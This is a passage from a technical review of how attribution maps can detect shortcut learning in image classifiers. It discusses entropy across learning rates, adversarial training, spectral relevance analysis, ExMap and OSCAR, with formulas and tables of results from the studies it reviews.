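AUROC again varied widely with the attribution method, even though the reference sets and distance were the same. Counterfactual modality attribution reached 0.987 on digits and 1.000 on X-rays. InterSHAP, an earlier method that also separates image, text and interaction, did practically as well, with 0.985 and 1.000. KernelSHAP, the regression-based version of SHAP, reached 0.774 and 0.655. MM-SHAP, which adds up Shapley values for words and image patches, scored 0.438 and 0.360, worse than guessing.

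The new method's main advantage over InterSHAP is that its edits show where the shortcut is. In one example, the model classified a 7 as a 0 when the marker was present, and erasing the marker restored the prediction to 7. The overlap between the edited region and the marker was 0.97 on digits and 0.84 on X-rays, where 1 is a perfect match. A reviewer who sees such an edit can judge whether the marker ought to matter. Each input takes 45 to 71 seconds of computing time.

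## Comparisons of attribution entropy across trained models

A developer who has trained the same network with several settings could compute each version's average attribution entropy and prefer the version with the lowest. This makes sense only if entropy rises with shortcut reliance. The main evidence that it does comes from Barsbey and colleagues' study of learning rates.

### Entropy and background share at different learning rates

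Barsbey and colleagues began with datasets that have a known shortcut. In Colored MNIST, most digits are coloured according to their class. Double MNIST shows two digits side by side, and only the left one determines the label. MNIST-CIFAR pairs a digit with a 32 × 32 pixel photograph from the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset, and the photograph determines the label. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, most pictures of a class have the same kind of corruption. Between 2.5% and 25% of the training images did not follow the pattern.

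They trained each network at a constant learning rate until it classified every training image correctly, usually with at least three random seeds per rate. In the test images, the shortcut no longer predicted the label. These are some of the ranges in their supplement:

| Dataset | Network | Learning rates | Lowest and highest test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | ResNet18 | 0.001–0.25 | 68.3–91.5% |
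| Double MNIST | ResNet50 | 0.001–0.1 | 42.0–95.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet18 | 0.001–0.25 | 26.2–47.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Fully connected | 0.001–0.01 | 35.2–35.4% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 0.001–0.5 | 35.2–47.8% |

Larger learning rates generally gave higher accuracy, though accuracy hardly changed for the fully connected network on MNIST-CIFAR. Barsbey and colleagues then asked whether large rates also help on ordinary image datasets by weakening shortcuts that nobody planted. Since they didn't know what those shortcuts were, they looked for two indirect signs in integrated gradients maps. The first was attribution entropy, because they assumed that a network relying on the background, or on an object's colour and texture, spreads its attribution more widely than one relying on the object's contours. The second was the share of attribution on the background, which they located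 with the segmentation network DeepLabV3.

As the learning rate rose on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy rose, and entropy and background share fell. The accuracy scales in the plots run from 60% to 75% for CIFAR-10 and from 30% to 45% for CIFAR-100. The plots have no scale for entropy or background share, and the supplement gives no ranges, so the size of either drop can't be determined from them. For ImageNet, where accuracy stayed between about 62.5% and 64%, Barsbey and colleagues published example maps but no entropy curve.

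Choosing the example maps for CIFAR also required labelled failures. Barsbey and colleagues trained ten networks at a low learning rate and ten at a high one, then picked test images that more than 75% of the high-rate networks and fewer than 25% of the low-rate networks classified correctly. On these images, the low-rate networks put much more attribution on backgrounds, colours and textures. That helps to explain why they failed, but images chosen this way are weak evidence of how the maps differ on average.

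Barsbey and colleagues didn't report entropy on the datasets with known shortcuts, which were the natural place to test it. On Double MNIST, they measured the share of attribution on the core digit. That share followed the same pattern across learning rates as class selectivity, which is how much more strongly a network's neurons respond to one class than to the others. This supports using a measure of where attribution falls. Entropy would probably do worse on this dataset because the two digits cover about the same area.

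### Why the two can fall together

Learning rate affects a network in several ways, so entropy and shortcut reliance can both fall without one being a sign of the other. Barsbey and colleagues attribute the drop in shortcut reliance to confident mistakes. Early in training, a network follows the shortcut and misclassifies the images that contradict it. A large learning rate makes the network's scores grow quickly, so these mistakes soon dominate the loss.

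Suppose there are two classes and the network prefers the class that the shortcut indicates by a margin of $k$ on every image. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-k})$ on an image that fits the shortcut and $\ln(1+e^{k})$ on one that contradicts it. If 2.5% of the images contradict it, they account for 10% of the total loss at $k=1$ and 95% at $k=5$. At the larger margin, training pushes the network away from the shortcut. This would happen whether the shortcut was a small tag or a whole background.

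Learning rate also affects how many features a network learns. *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us* reports that well-chosen large initial rates lead to a sparse set of features relevant to the task, while starting with too small a rate pushes the network towards learning all features at once. A network that uses fewer features could produce more concentrated maps even if those features were spurious. Batch size, the number of examples per training step, may confound the comparison in the same way. *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* reports that smaller batches and larger learning rates both reduce reliance on shortcuts.

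A common cause can produce a strong correlation on its own. Let $r_{HA}$ be the correlation between entropy and accuracy without the shortcut, and $r_{HL}$ and $r_{AL}$ their correlations with the learning rate. The correlation that remains after allowing for the learning rate is

$$r_{HA\cdot L} = \frac{r_{HA} - r_{HL}\,r_{AL}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{HL}^2)(1-r_{AL}^2)}} .$$

If $r_{HL} = -0.9$ and $r_{AL} = 0.9$, then entropy and accuracy can have a correlation of $-0.81$ even when their partial correlation, controlling for learning rate, is zero. In that case, the developer, who chose the learning rate and so already knows it, would learn nothing more about accuracy by measuring entropy.

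Barsbey and colleagues found that some learning rates were large enough to improve accuracy but not to make the activations inside the network sparser. They concluded that sparse activations are a side effect of large learning rates and not the reason for better generalisation. Attribution entropy may also be a side effect.

### Shortcuts that spread the map and shortcuts that concentrate it

The assumption that shortcuts spread the map fits backgrounds, image-wide noise and blur. A hospital tag or a marker in the corner should do the opposite, because it covers less of the picture than the object does. As the earlier 16-cell example showed, an alarm for high entropy then misses the shortcut. Partial reliance complicates matters further. If a share $\lambda$ of the attribution lies evenly on a shortcut of $m_s$ cells and the rest lies evenly on an object of $m_c$ other cells, the entropy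 is

$$H = \lambda \log_2 m_s + (1-\lambda)\log_2 m_c - \lambda\log_2\lambda - (1-\lambda)\log_2(1-\lambda).$$

The last two terms are the cost of dividing attribution between two places, and they are largest at an even split. Take a Grad-CAM map of 14 × 14 cells with an object that covers 40 of them. These are the entropies in bits:

| Shortcut | No reliance | 10% of attribution | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
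| Tag (2 cells) | 5.32 | 5.36 | 4.16 | 1.00 |
| Second object (40 cells) | 5.32 | 5.79 | 6.32 | 5.32 |
| Background (156 cells) | 5.32 | 5.99 | 7.30 | 7.29 |

Entropy rises slightly when a network relies a little on the tag, and falls when it relies on the tag heavily. When the shortcut is a second object of the same size, a network that relies on it entirely has the same entropy as one that doesn't rely on it. When the shortcut is the background, entropy can't distinguish half reliance from complete reliance.

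A single threshold therefore can't catch both tags and backgrounds, and both an upper and a lower threshold would depend on the size of the object. A sound network has an entropy of 3.32 bits for an object of 10 cells and 6.64 bits for one of 100 cells. This difference is larger than the 2 bits between the object and the background in the table. Averaging over the same images for every network removes some of the variation, but the developer still has to know whether to worry about a rise or a fall in entropy.

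The formula also shows that entropy depends on background share, so the two are not independent evidence. In the last row of the table, moving attribution from the background to the object lowers the entropy when the background's share is below 80%. The two CIFAR curves may therefore partly measure the same thing.

A network that relies on fur texture may spread attribution over the whole animal, while one that relies on the animal's outline does not. But fur may be a good cue for cats wherever people use the model, and testing on plain CIFAR images can't show whether it is.

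There is a theoretical case for preferring concentrated maps. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that rules depending on few features carry over to new data if the old and new distributions overlap enough on the features that matter and on those the rule uses. This condition can fail if every diseased scan in training has a tag and no healthy scan does, because healthy scans with a tag may be common elsewhere. The rule "tag means disease" would then fail on new data even though it uses only one feature.

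Even measures that use position may miss the cause of a failure. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained networks with masks that marked the features a human expert considered important. Accuracy under distribution shift improved, but how far a network's attributions moved towards those features did not correspond strongly to how well it generalised. They suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a location in the image.

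### Adversarial training also concentrates the maps

Another way to get concentrated maps is adversarial training, which replaces each training input with a slightly altered version that raises the model's loss as much as possible. In the usual form, no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Chalasani and colleagues worked out the effect for networks with one layer of weights $w$ and labels $y = \pm 1$. The worst alteration shifts every feature against its weight, so the loss becomes

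$$g\big(\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 - y\,\langle w, x\rangle\big),$$

where $g$ is an increasing convex function and $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Define the strength of feature $i$ as $a_i$, the average of $y\,x_i$ after centring. If the feature is independent of the others given the label, and its weight has the right sign, an average training step changes the size of the weight by at most a positive constant times $|a_i| - \varepsilon$. Weights of features weaker than $\varepsilon$ therefore shrink towards zero. In such a network the integrated gradients are proportional to $(x_i - x'_i)\,w_i$, so the maps become sparser as well.

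Deeper networks behaved similarly in their experiments. Adversarial training raised the average Gini index of integrated gradients by 0.06 on handwritten digits and clothing images, and by 0.08 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by 0.8 points for digits, 4.7 for clothing and 0.6 for CIFAR-10. Directly penalising large weights raised the index by only 0.004 to 0.022 on these image sets. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) traced the effect in two-layer networks to an implicit penalty of the same type, and confirmed with two other measures that the gradients become sparser.

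Adversarial training removes features that are weak in the training data, whether or not they are spurious. Suppose a core feature always equals $0.1y$, and a shortcut equals $y$ in 95% of cases and $-y$ in the rest. Their strengths are 0.1 and 0.9. The core feature alone would classify every case correctly, but an adversary with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ can reverse its sign, so adversarial training shrinks its weight and keeps the shortcut's. The resulting model withstands small alterations, has a very concentrated map and relies entirely on the shortcut. Tiny changes to pixels can't erase a bright tag or turn a forest into a lake, so robustness to such changes doesn't protect the model when tags and forests stop predicting the label.

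Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found this conflict in linear regression with Gaussian data. When each pixel could change by at most $\varepsilon$, adversarial training increased reliance on spurious features only if they had a larger scale than the core features, as in the example. When the limit applied to the total size of the alteration (the sum of the absolute changes or the square root of the summed squares), reliance increased regardless of scale. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) reports counterexamples with smaller alterations, so the conflict isn't universal.

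Sharper maps may also come from a change in the geometry of the network's decision boundaries, the surfaces where the predicted class changes. A gradient map is most informative when it points straight at the nearest boundary. Wang and colleagues show that adversarially trained networks have smoother boundaries, so their gradients point more directly at the nearest one. On ImageNet, the average distance between the gradient map and the direction of the nearest boundary they could find was 8.48 for a standard network and between 0.41 and 2.25 for three robust ones. They also obtained more concentrated maps from standard networks by starting integrated gradients at a nearby boundary point instead of a black image. This didn't change the networks, so their reliance on shortcuts stayed the same.

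### Standard and robust CLIP models

CLIP is a widely used model that represents images and texts as vectors so that matching pairs lie close together. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (Bok, Waseda et al., 2026) compares the standard version with four adversarially trained ones. All share an architecture, but the adversarially trained versions differ in training method (FARE or TeCoA) and in the largest change allowed per pixel (2/255 or 4/255). For each version, the researchers trained a linear decoder to predict an image's vector from a brain scan of someone viewing the image. They then masked patches of the image and recorded how much the similarity between the predicted and actual vectors fell. The resulting maps therefore show which patches matter for this match, not for a classification.

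These results are for one participant. Normalised entropy is entropy divided by its maximum. The last column gives the overlap between the top 1% of pixels in each version's map and the top 1% in standard CLIP's map.

| Version | Mean normalised entropy | Mean Gini index | Range of Gini index over images | Overlap with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 0.991 | 0.233 | 0.08–0.42 | – |
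| FARE, 2/255 | 0.989 | 0.252 | 0.06–0.56 | 0.08 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 0.987 | 0.265 | 0.05–0.61 | 0.06 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 0.989 | 0.236 | 0.05–0.59 | 0.04 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 0.988 | 0.247 | 0.05–0.63 | 0.04 |

The average entropies are almost the same across versions, although the most important pixels hardly overlap. The Gini index differs a little more between versions, but far less than it does between images.

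The versions did differ when Bok and colleagues reduced the maps' resolution by keeping only the highest score in each neighbourhood. The entropy of standard CLIP's maps stayed roughly constant, while the entropy of the robust versions' maps fell. The Gini index separated the versions in the same way. Averaging each neighbourhood gave the same contrast, although standard CLIP's values changed more than when only the highest scores were kept.

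Coarser maps can reveal a difference because their entropy depends partly on how the attribution is arranged. For example, two 8 × 8 maps might each spread attribution evenly over four cells, which form a square in one map and lie in the four corners of the other. Both maps have an entropy of 2 bits. After the cells are merged into four quarters, the first map has 0 bits if the square lies within one quarter, and the second still has 2. Entropy at lower resolution can therefore distinguish compact from scattered attribution, but it can't show whether the attribution falls on a tag or a beak.

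Bok and colleagues also checked whether the decoders relied on image backgrounds. The standard decoder's attributions noticeably included the background in some images, but they found no clear statistical evidence that this happened more than with the robust decoders. Many of the photographs contain several objects, and human vision may also use the surroundings. They therefore interpret their results as differences in which features the decoders use, not as proof of spurious reliance.

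### How to test entropy as a predictor

A proper test would begin with networks whose shortcut reliance is known. Researchers could plant tags, second objects and backgrounds in separate datasets, then measure how often adding or swapping the shortcut changes a prediction. Barsbey and colleagues' networks would be a convenient place to start, since they already cover a wide range of accuracies. The fully connected network on MNIST-CIFAR would be a useful control because its accuracy barely changed with the learning rate. A large change in its entropy would suggest that entropy changes with the learning rate itself.

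The networks should also differ in more than learning rate. Barsbey and colleagues varied batch size, momentum, weight penalties and the loss function too, and on Colored MNIST each changed accuracy by about 17 to 24 points. If entropy predicts shortcut reliance, the relation should hold among networks with the same learning rate and across these other settings.

Comparing attribution entropy across trained models requires many networks. With ten independent networks, an observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89. With a hundred, the interval is about 0.46 to 0.71. Networks that differ only in their random seed tend to resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent networks.

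Researchers would have to fix the attribution method, the map resolution and whether high or low entropy counts as a warning before looking at the test results. They could make these choices using some shortcuts and architectures, then calculate the correlation on others. If they chose and tested a rule only on background shortcuts, they would not know whether it works for tags.

Finally, entropy has to add information beyond simpler measures, such as average confidence on unlabelled images. Average confidence takes only one evaluation per image, and it may also change with the learning rate because large rates make scores grow. The researchers could predict shortcut reliance from confidence and training settings, with and without entropy, and compare the errors on networks not used to fit either prediction. Computing the maps would be justified only if including entropy clearly reduced the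 errors.

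## Searching a whole dataset's attribution maps for shortcuts

An average over thousands of attribution maps can hide a shortcut that affects only some of them. If a network recognises most horses by their shape but a fifth of them by a photographer's tag, the average entropy of its maps may look ordinary even though the maps fall into two groups. Several methods search a dataset for such patterns, and some need no labelled failures. A person still has to interpret the results, because a network that uses no shortcuts can also recognise the same class in several ways.

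### Spectral relevance analysis

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to find these groups. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

SpRAy begins by computing a map for every image of a class. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the class score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. If $z_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ contributes to neuron $j$ in the next layer, and $R_j$ is the part of the score that has reached neuron $j$, then neuron $i$ receives

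$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j .$$

Each layer passes on everything it receives, so the pixel scores add up to the class score.

The next step shrinks all the maps to the same small size and links them in a graph. Each map $h_i$ is a node, and the weight of a link is the similarity of the two maps, for instance

$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

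where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Let $S$ be the matrix of similarities and $D$ the diagonal matrix of its row sums. The eigenvalues of

$$L = I - D^{-1}S,$$

sorted from smallest to largest, indicate how many groups there are. Each well-separated group contributes one eigenvalue near zero, so the analyst looks for a large jump between successive eigenvalues, called an eigengap.

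Suppose a class has six maps, four with attribution on the horse and two on a tag. If similarity is 1 within each group and 0.1 between them, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.21, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The largest jump comes after the second eigenvalue, which indicates two groups. If the shortcut changes the maps only slightly, so that similarity between the groups is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.90, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The largest jump then comes after the first eigenvalue, and the maps appear to form a single group.

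The eigenvectors show which cluster each map belongs to. In the first case, the second eigenvector has one value for all four horse maps and a value of the opposite sign for both tag maps. A standard clustering algorithm groups the maps by their entries in the first few eigenvectors (the spectral embedding), and a person then looks at examples from each cluster.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to an older type of image classifier, based on Fisher vectors, that they had trained on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag. They found that the classifier recognised horses in four ways: by the horse and rider, by hurdles and other riding equipment, by the tag in upright pictures, and by the tag in wide ones. They confirmed the shortcut by editing pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the prediction "horse", and pasting it onto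 a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

Individual maps had already revealed the tag, so a second result is better evidence that SpRAy can find unknown shortcuts. For a neural network trained on similar photographs, the aeroplane class had large eigengaps. In one cluster of aeroplane maps, the attribution fell on the borders that the software had added to make the pictures square. For aeroplanes, these borders mostly continued the plain blue of the sky. The researchers had looked through maps from all 20 classes without noticing the attribution on the borders. Changing how the software filled the borders strongly changed the network's output.

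SpRAy needs the images of one class and a person who can judge the clusters, but no labelled failures. An eigengap alone is not enough to warn of a shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues also show a network that recognises some ships by the wheelhouse, others by the sails and others by the bow, which could produce separate clusters without any shortcut. SpRAy can also miss a shortcut that the network relies on in every image. For example, if the network recognises every bird in the dataset by the sky behind it, no second group of maps will stand out.

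Position also affects the result when the software compares maps cell by cell. Maps that highlight a horse on the left and a horse on the right look different, while maps that highlight tags in the same corner look alike. An artefact with a fixed position is therefore easier to find than a background that varies from picture to picture.

### Ranking a thousand classes

ImageNet has too many classes for anyone to compare their eigenvalues by hand. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, therefore score each class by how cleanly its maps separate into clusters. Let $x_i$ be the position of map $i$ in the spectral embedding, $\mu_k$ the mean of cluster $k$, and $\mu$ the overall mean. Fisher discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, looks for directions in which the spread between clusters is large compared with the spread within them:

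$$S^{(b)} = \sum_k (\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^{\top}, \qquad S^{(w)} = \sum_k \sum_{i \in k} (x_i-\mu_k)(x_i-\mu_k)^{\top}.$$

This gives a separability score $R$ for each way of clustering the maps. The score of the class is the average over a set $\mathbb{K}$ of clusterings,

$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|}\sum_{C \in \mathbb{K}} R(C).$$

A developer can compute $\tau$, an attribution statistic for a whole class, without labelled failures, and then inspect the classes with the highest values first. $\tau$ is more useful for ranking classes than for setting off an alarm at a fixed value, because clustering algorithms will divide even a single cloud of points into parts that look somewhat separate. Anders and colleagues also point out that whether a feature is an artefact or a legitimate cue often depends on what people expect of the model and on expert knowledge.

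Once a person has identified a cluster as an artefact, its images can serve as labels for removing the artefact's influence. Anders and colleagues fit a linear classifier to the network's inner activations for images with and without it. This gives a direction $v$ of length 1 that represents the artefact. One remedy inserts a layer that moves every activation $x$ to the same position along this direction,

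$$h(x) = x + v v^{\top}(z - x),$$

where $z$ is the average activation of images without the artefact. Later layers can then no longer use the direction to distinguish images, but they also lose any legitimate information that lies along it. The other remedy adds the artefact to images of other classes and continues training, so that the artefact no longer indicates the class.

### How well the clusters match a known shortcut

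Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested whether SpRAy could identify the images that contradict a shortcut. A developer can use these images to rebalance the training data. Four of the five tasks had only 1,000 images for training and validation, and each came in two versions. In the symmetric version, 98% of each class followed the shortcut. In the asymmetric version, 98% of one class followed it, and the other class was split evenly between the two values of the shortcut feature. The fifth task, classifying ovarian follicles, used an unmodified medical dataset.

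The counts below follow from the percentages that Delzer and Bender report.

| Task | Shortcut | Exceptions | Marked by SpRAy | Correctly marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, symmetric | Background brightness | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Brightness of a square, asymmetric | Background brightness | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | Opacity of a watermark | 20 | 42 | 13 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | Opacity of a watermark | 10 | No usable clusters | – |
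| Blond hair, both versions | Gender | 20 and 10 | No usable clusters | – |
| Cancer in tissue, symmetric | Hospital's colour cast | 20 | No usable clusters in one class | – |
| Cancer in tissue, asymmetric | Hospital's colour cast | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Stage of an ovarian follicle | Size | 239 | 237 | 162 |

(The study's text names the symmetric version of the smiling task as the one that failed, but its tables show results for that version and none for the asymmetric one.)

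SpRAy was reliable only for the squares. In the smiling task, more than two thirds of the images it marked as exceptions were not exceptions. In the asymmetric cancer task, it found nine of the ten exceptions, but in the other class, where each hospital supplied half of the images, only about 67% of its labels were right.

A developer who didn't already know the shortcut would probably get worse results. Clustering algorithms almost never produced usable labels, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots of the spectral embedding. They had first tried many settings, and the choice of network layer mattered most. An intermediate layer worked best for the squares, while the last or second-to-last layer usually worked best for the other tasks. They chose the settings knowing which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't know could reproduce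 the clusters.

These tasks were harder than finding the horse tag. A class contained only ten exceptions among 500 images, whereas a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag. When Delzer and Bender instead coloured half of the zeros in a set of handwritten digits red, the maps formed two clear clusters. The watermark was also present in every face image and its opacity varied continuously, so the images did not divide sharply into those with and without it.

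SpRAy sometimes found patterns other than the shortcut under study. It grouped some tissue images by a black bar that covered part of the picture and, in the sample, appeared in only one class. It grouped faces by background colour instead of by gender. Delzer and Bender counted these cases as failures because the clusters didn't match the shortcut they were studying, but such cases might be the most useful results for someone searching for unknown shortcuts. They did not test whether the networks relied on the bar or the background colour.

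Errors in the cluster labels carry over to the methods that use them. The next table gives average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the four groups formed by class and shortcut. Group DRO, a training method from Sagawa and colleagues, gives more weight to groups with high loss. RR-ClArC builds on the work of Anders and colleagues and penalises the network for responding to the artefact's direction. For both methods, the first number comes from true group labels and the second from SpRAy's labels. Counterfactual knowledge distillation uses no group labels.

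| Task | Uncorrected | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | Counterfactual knowledge distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, symmetric | 51.1% | 61.3% / 64.2% | 79.6% / 86.8% | 94.5% |
| Square, asymmetric | 68.1% | 77.1% / 76.8% | 92.4% / 90.4% | 91.5% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 56.3% / 59.6% | 68.7% / 57.0% | 79.6% |
| Cancer, asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.0% / 77.0% | 75.1% / 75.8% | 75.4% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 79.2% / 73.5% | 79.8% / 68.8% | 83.9% |

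On the follicle task, RR-ClArC with SpRAy's labels did worse than no correction. In a few other cases, SpRAy's labels gave better results than the true labels, probably by chance. Outside the follicle task, the validation sets had only two images from each small group, so one image could change which settings looked best.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine versions when the other methods had true labels. It edits each image until the network changes its prediction, and a teacher then judges whether the class has really changed. If only the watermark has changed, the edited image goes into the training set with its original label. This produces labelled failures on demand. In practice the teacher would be a human expert, but the study used a network trained on balanced data. With four edits for each of 1,000 images, an expert would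 have to judge 4,000 pictures.

### Retraining on the clusters without inspecting them

*ExMap* leaves out the human inspection. It computes LRP maps for the validation images, clusters them, and uses the largest gap among the ten smallest eigenvalues to choose the number of clusters. It then treats each combination of class label and cluster as a group. An existing method retrains the network using these groups in place of the true ones, for example by refitting the last layer on balanced data. Nobody has to interpret the clusters, but the validation images need class labels.

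On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 76.8% to 92.5%, while accuracy on the easiest group fell from 99.6% to 97.4%. Group DRO, which used true group labels for the training and validation images, reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%. On CelebA, with blond hair as the label and gender as the shortcut, standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, and *ExMap* came within 5 points of Group DRO's 88.9%.

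The Waterbirds result depends partly on the validation set. Half of that set consists of labelled cases that contradict the shortcut, and retraining on them would weaken the shortcut even with poor clusters. The CelebA result is stronger evidence for the clusters, since blond men are rare in CelebA's validation set too.

*ExMap* also did better than GEORGE, a similar method that clusters the network's inner activations, on every dataset compared. The paper's explanation is that activations mix relevant and irrelevant features, while the maps keep only what matters for the prediction. *ExMap*'s results are compatible with Delzer and Bender's poor results from automatic clustering, because clusters that only roughly match the true groups can still make the retraining data more balanced, and *ExMap* had more images to work with.

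The clusters also don't depend on a named shortcut. The UrbanCars dataset has two shortcuts, the background and a nearby object. City cars tend to appear with city backgrounds and objects, and country cars with country ones. Correcting a network for one of these shortcuts can increase its reliance on the other. *ExMap* reports that its clusters help against both.

### Comparing maps with those of a suspected attribute

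OSCAR, the three-network method of Achara and colleagues described in the section on planted shortcuts, starts with a named attribute that is suspected of being a shortcut. It checks whether the tested network departs from a balanced baseline in the same image regions as a network trained to predict that attribute. The partial correlations were high in all three datasets they used, and the ranges cover different ways of dividing the images into regions.

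| Task and suspected attribute | ResNet50 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, gender (CelebA) | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.86 |
| Fluid around the lungs, sex (CheXpert X-rays) | 0.90–0.92 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Alzheimer's disease, sex (ADNI brain scans) | 0.89 | – |

In the Alzheimer's task, only 29 of the 1,347 scans used to train the tested network contradicted the shortcut. The rest showed either healthy women or men with the disease. The researchers used 95 anatomical regions from a brain atlas, which works only after software has aligned every scan with the atlas.

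How Achara and colleagues divided the pictures made little difference, but the balanced baseline network was essential. Without it, the correlation between the tested network and the attribute network hardly changed on the X-rays as the researchers weakened the shortcut. Two networks can use the same parts of the chest for unrelated reasons, and only the comparison with the baseline removes that overlap.

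To test for significance, they shuffled the regions 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled data gave a correlation as large as the real one. This treats the regions as independent, but neighbouring regions usually have similar scores because Grad-CAM enlarges a grid of about 7 × 7 cells to fill the picture. The p-values are therefore probably too small. The fall in the correlation as the training data became more balanced is better evidence.

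OSCAR also shows which regions account for the correlation. Let $z_{1,r}$ and $z_{2,r}$ be the standardised departures of the tested network and the attribute network from what the baseline's profile predicts for region $r$. The contribution of the region is their product, and over $n$ regions

$$\rho = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{r=1}^{n} z_{1,r}\,z_{2,r}.$$

In CelebA networks with a strong shortcut, the lower face contributed most, and the emphasis moved towards the hair as the training data became more balanced. On the X-rays, the contributions were spread out. Achara and colleagues suggest that the shadow of breast tissue may be part of the cue.

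They then used these contributions to correct the network without retraining it. Before the last layer, they reduced the activations in regions associated with gender or sex and increased those in regions associated with the task. For ResNet50 on CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. When they moved the same contributions to other places in the picture, it averaged 21.1%. For InceptionV3 on CelebA, it rose from 17.2% to 38.0%. On the X-rays, it rose from 25.9% to 30.3% for ResNet50 and fell from 34.6% to 33.4% for InceptionV3. The correlation didn't depend on labelled failures, but the correction did, because they chose its strength using three quarters at a time of a labelled test set in which half of the images contradicted the shortcut.

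### Information that a network contains but may not use

As reported earlier, testing whether gender can be predicted from a network's inner activations did not separate biased from balanced CelebA networks. Achara and colleagues ran the same test on the X-rays, using a simple linear classifier called a probe. For ResNet50, the probe's AUROC for sex was 0.92 after training with the strongest shortcut and 0.91 after balanced training, although worst-group accuracy differed greatly between the two networks. For InceptionV3, the AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.76, so probes are sometimes informative.

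A network can contain information about sex because the attribute affects the whole image, even if its last layer ignores that information. Achara and colleagues also removed the direction that represented the attribute from the biased networks, and classification performance stayed the same. The networks may not have used that direction, or they may have had the same information elsewhere, so this test cannot rule out the shortcut. A more direct test would be to change the attribute in the input and see whether the prediction changes, but this is difficult for a cue as diffuse as sex in a chest X-ray.

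### Several shortcut patterns in one dataset

OSCAR averages over all test images, so it can miss a shortcut that appears in different places in different images. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) compute the region contributions separately for each image. They make one map showing where the tested network resembles the attribute network and another showing where it resembles the balanced baseline. They then use non-negative matrix factorisation to describe each image's pair of maps as a mixture of eight recurring patterns.

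The patterns can help a reviewer find errors. The researchers split a labelled test set in half and used one half to estimate the error rate associated with each pattern. They ranked the images in the other half by their mixture of patterns, then measured what share of the network's errors fell in the top 20%. Selecting the same number of images at random would find 20% of the errors.

| Dataset and suspected attribute | Errors found, vision transformer | Errors found, ResNet50 |
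|---|---|---|
| CelebA, gender | 63.5% | 59.3% |
| CheXpert, sex | 57.1% | 40.2% |
| Waterbirds, background | 48.1% | 73.8% |
| Camelyon17, medical centre | 43.4% | 46.2% |
| ISIC2019 skin images, data source | 40.2% | 31.5% |

Random selection is a weak baseline here because half of each test set consists of images that contradict the shortcut. If all the errors were spread evenly over that half, someone who knew each image's group could find 40% of them within the same 20% budget by picking from that half at random. The CelebA results are clearly better than that, but the result for ResNet50 on the skin images is worse. The selection also varied between training runs, with two independently trained sets of networks agreeing on only 26–53% of the images.

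This ranking needs more supervision than OSCAR's correlation. Besides the suspected attribute and the two extra networks, it needs labelled errors to identify which patterns are risky. For developers who don't already suspect an attribute, Achara and colleagues propose finding candidates with other methods, then testing them one at a time.

A high contribution doesn't necessarily mean that the network relies on a region, because the contribution is a product and is also positive when both networks rank the region lower than the baseline predicts. The researchers therefore masked an eighth of each picture and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups. For ResNet50 on Waterbirds, this gap was 24 points without masks. Random masks widened it by 35 points. With masks based on the maps of the recurring patterns, hiding the regions associated with the bird task widened it by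 59 points, and hiding those associated with the background widened it by 2. The maps therefore distinguished regions that matter for the task from the rest, but hiding the suspected shortcut regions did not reduce the bias, perhaps because enough of the background remained visible.

Changing activations inside the network worked better. Reducing those in shortcut regions and increasing those in task regions narrowed the gap by 0.1 to 12.8 points on all five datasets and for both types of network. When the researchers moved the shortcut contributions to random places before suppressing those regions, the gap never narrowed by more than 1.4 points, and it widened by 7.1 points for the vision transformer on Waterbirds.

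## Attribution statistics as signs of errors, poor calibration and unfamiliar inputs

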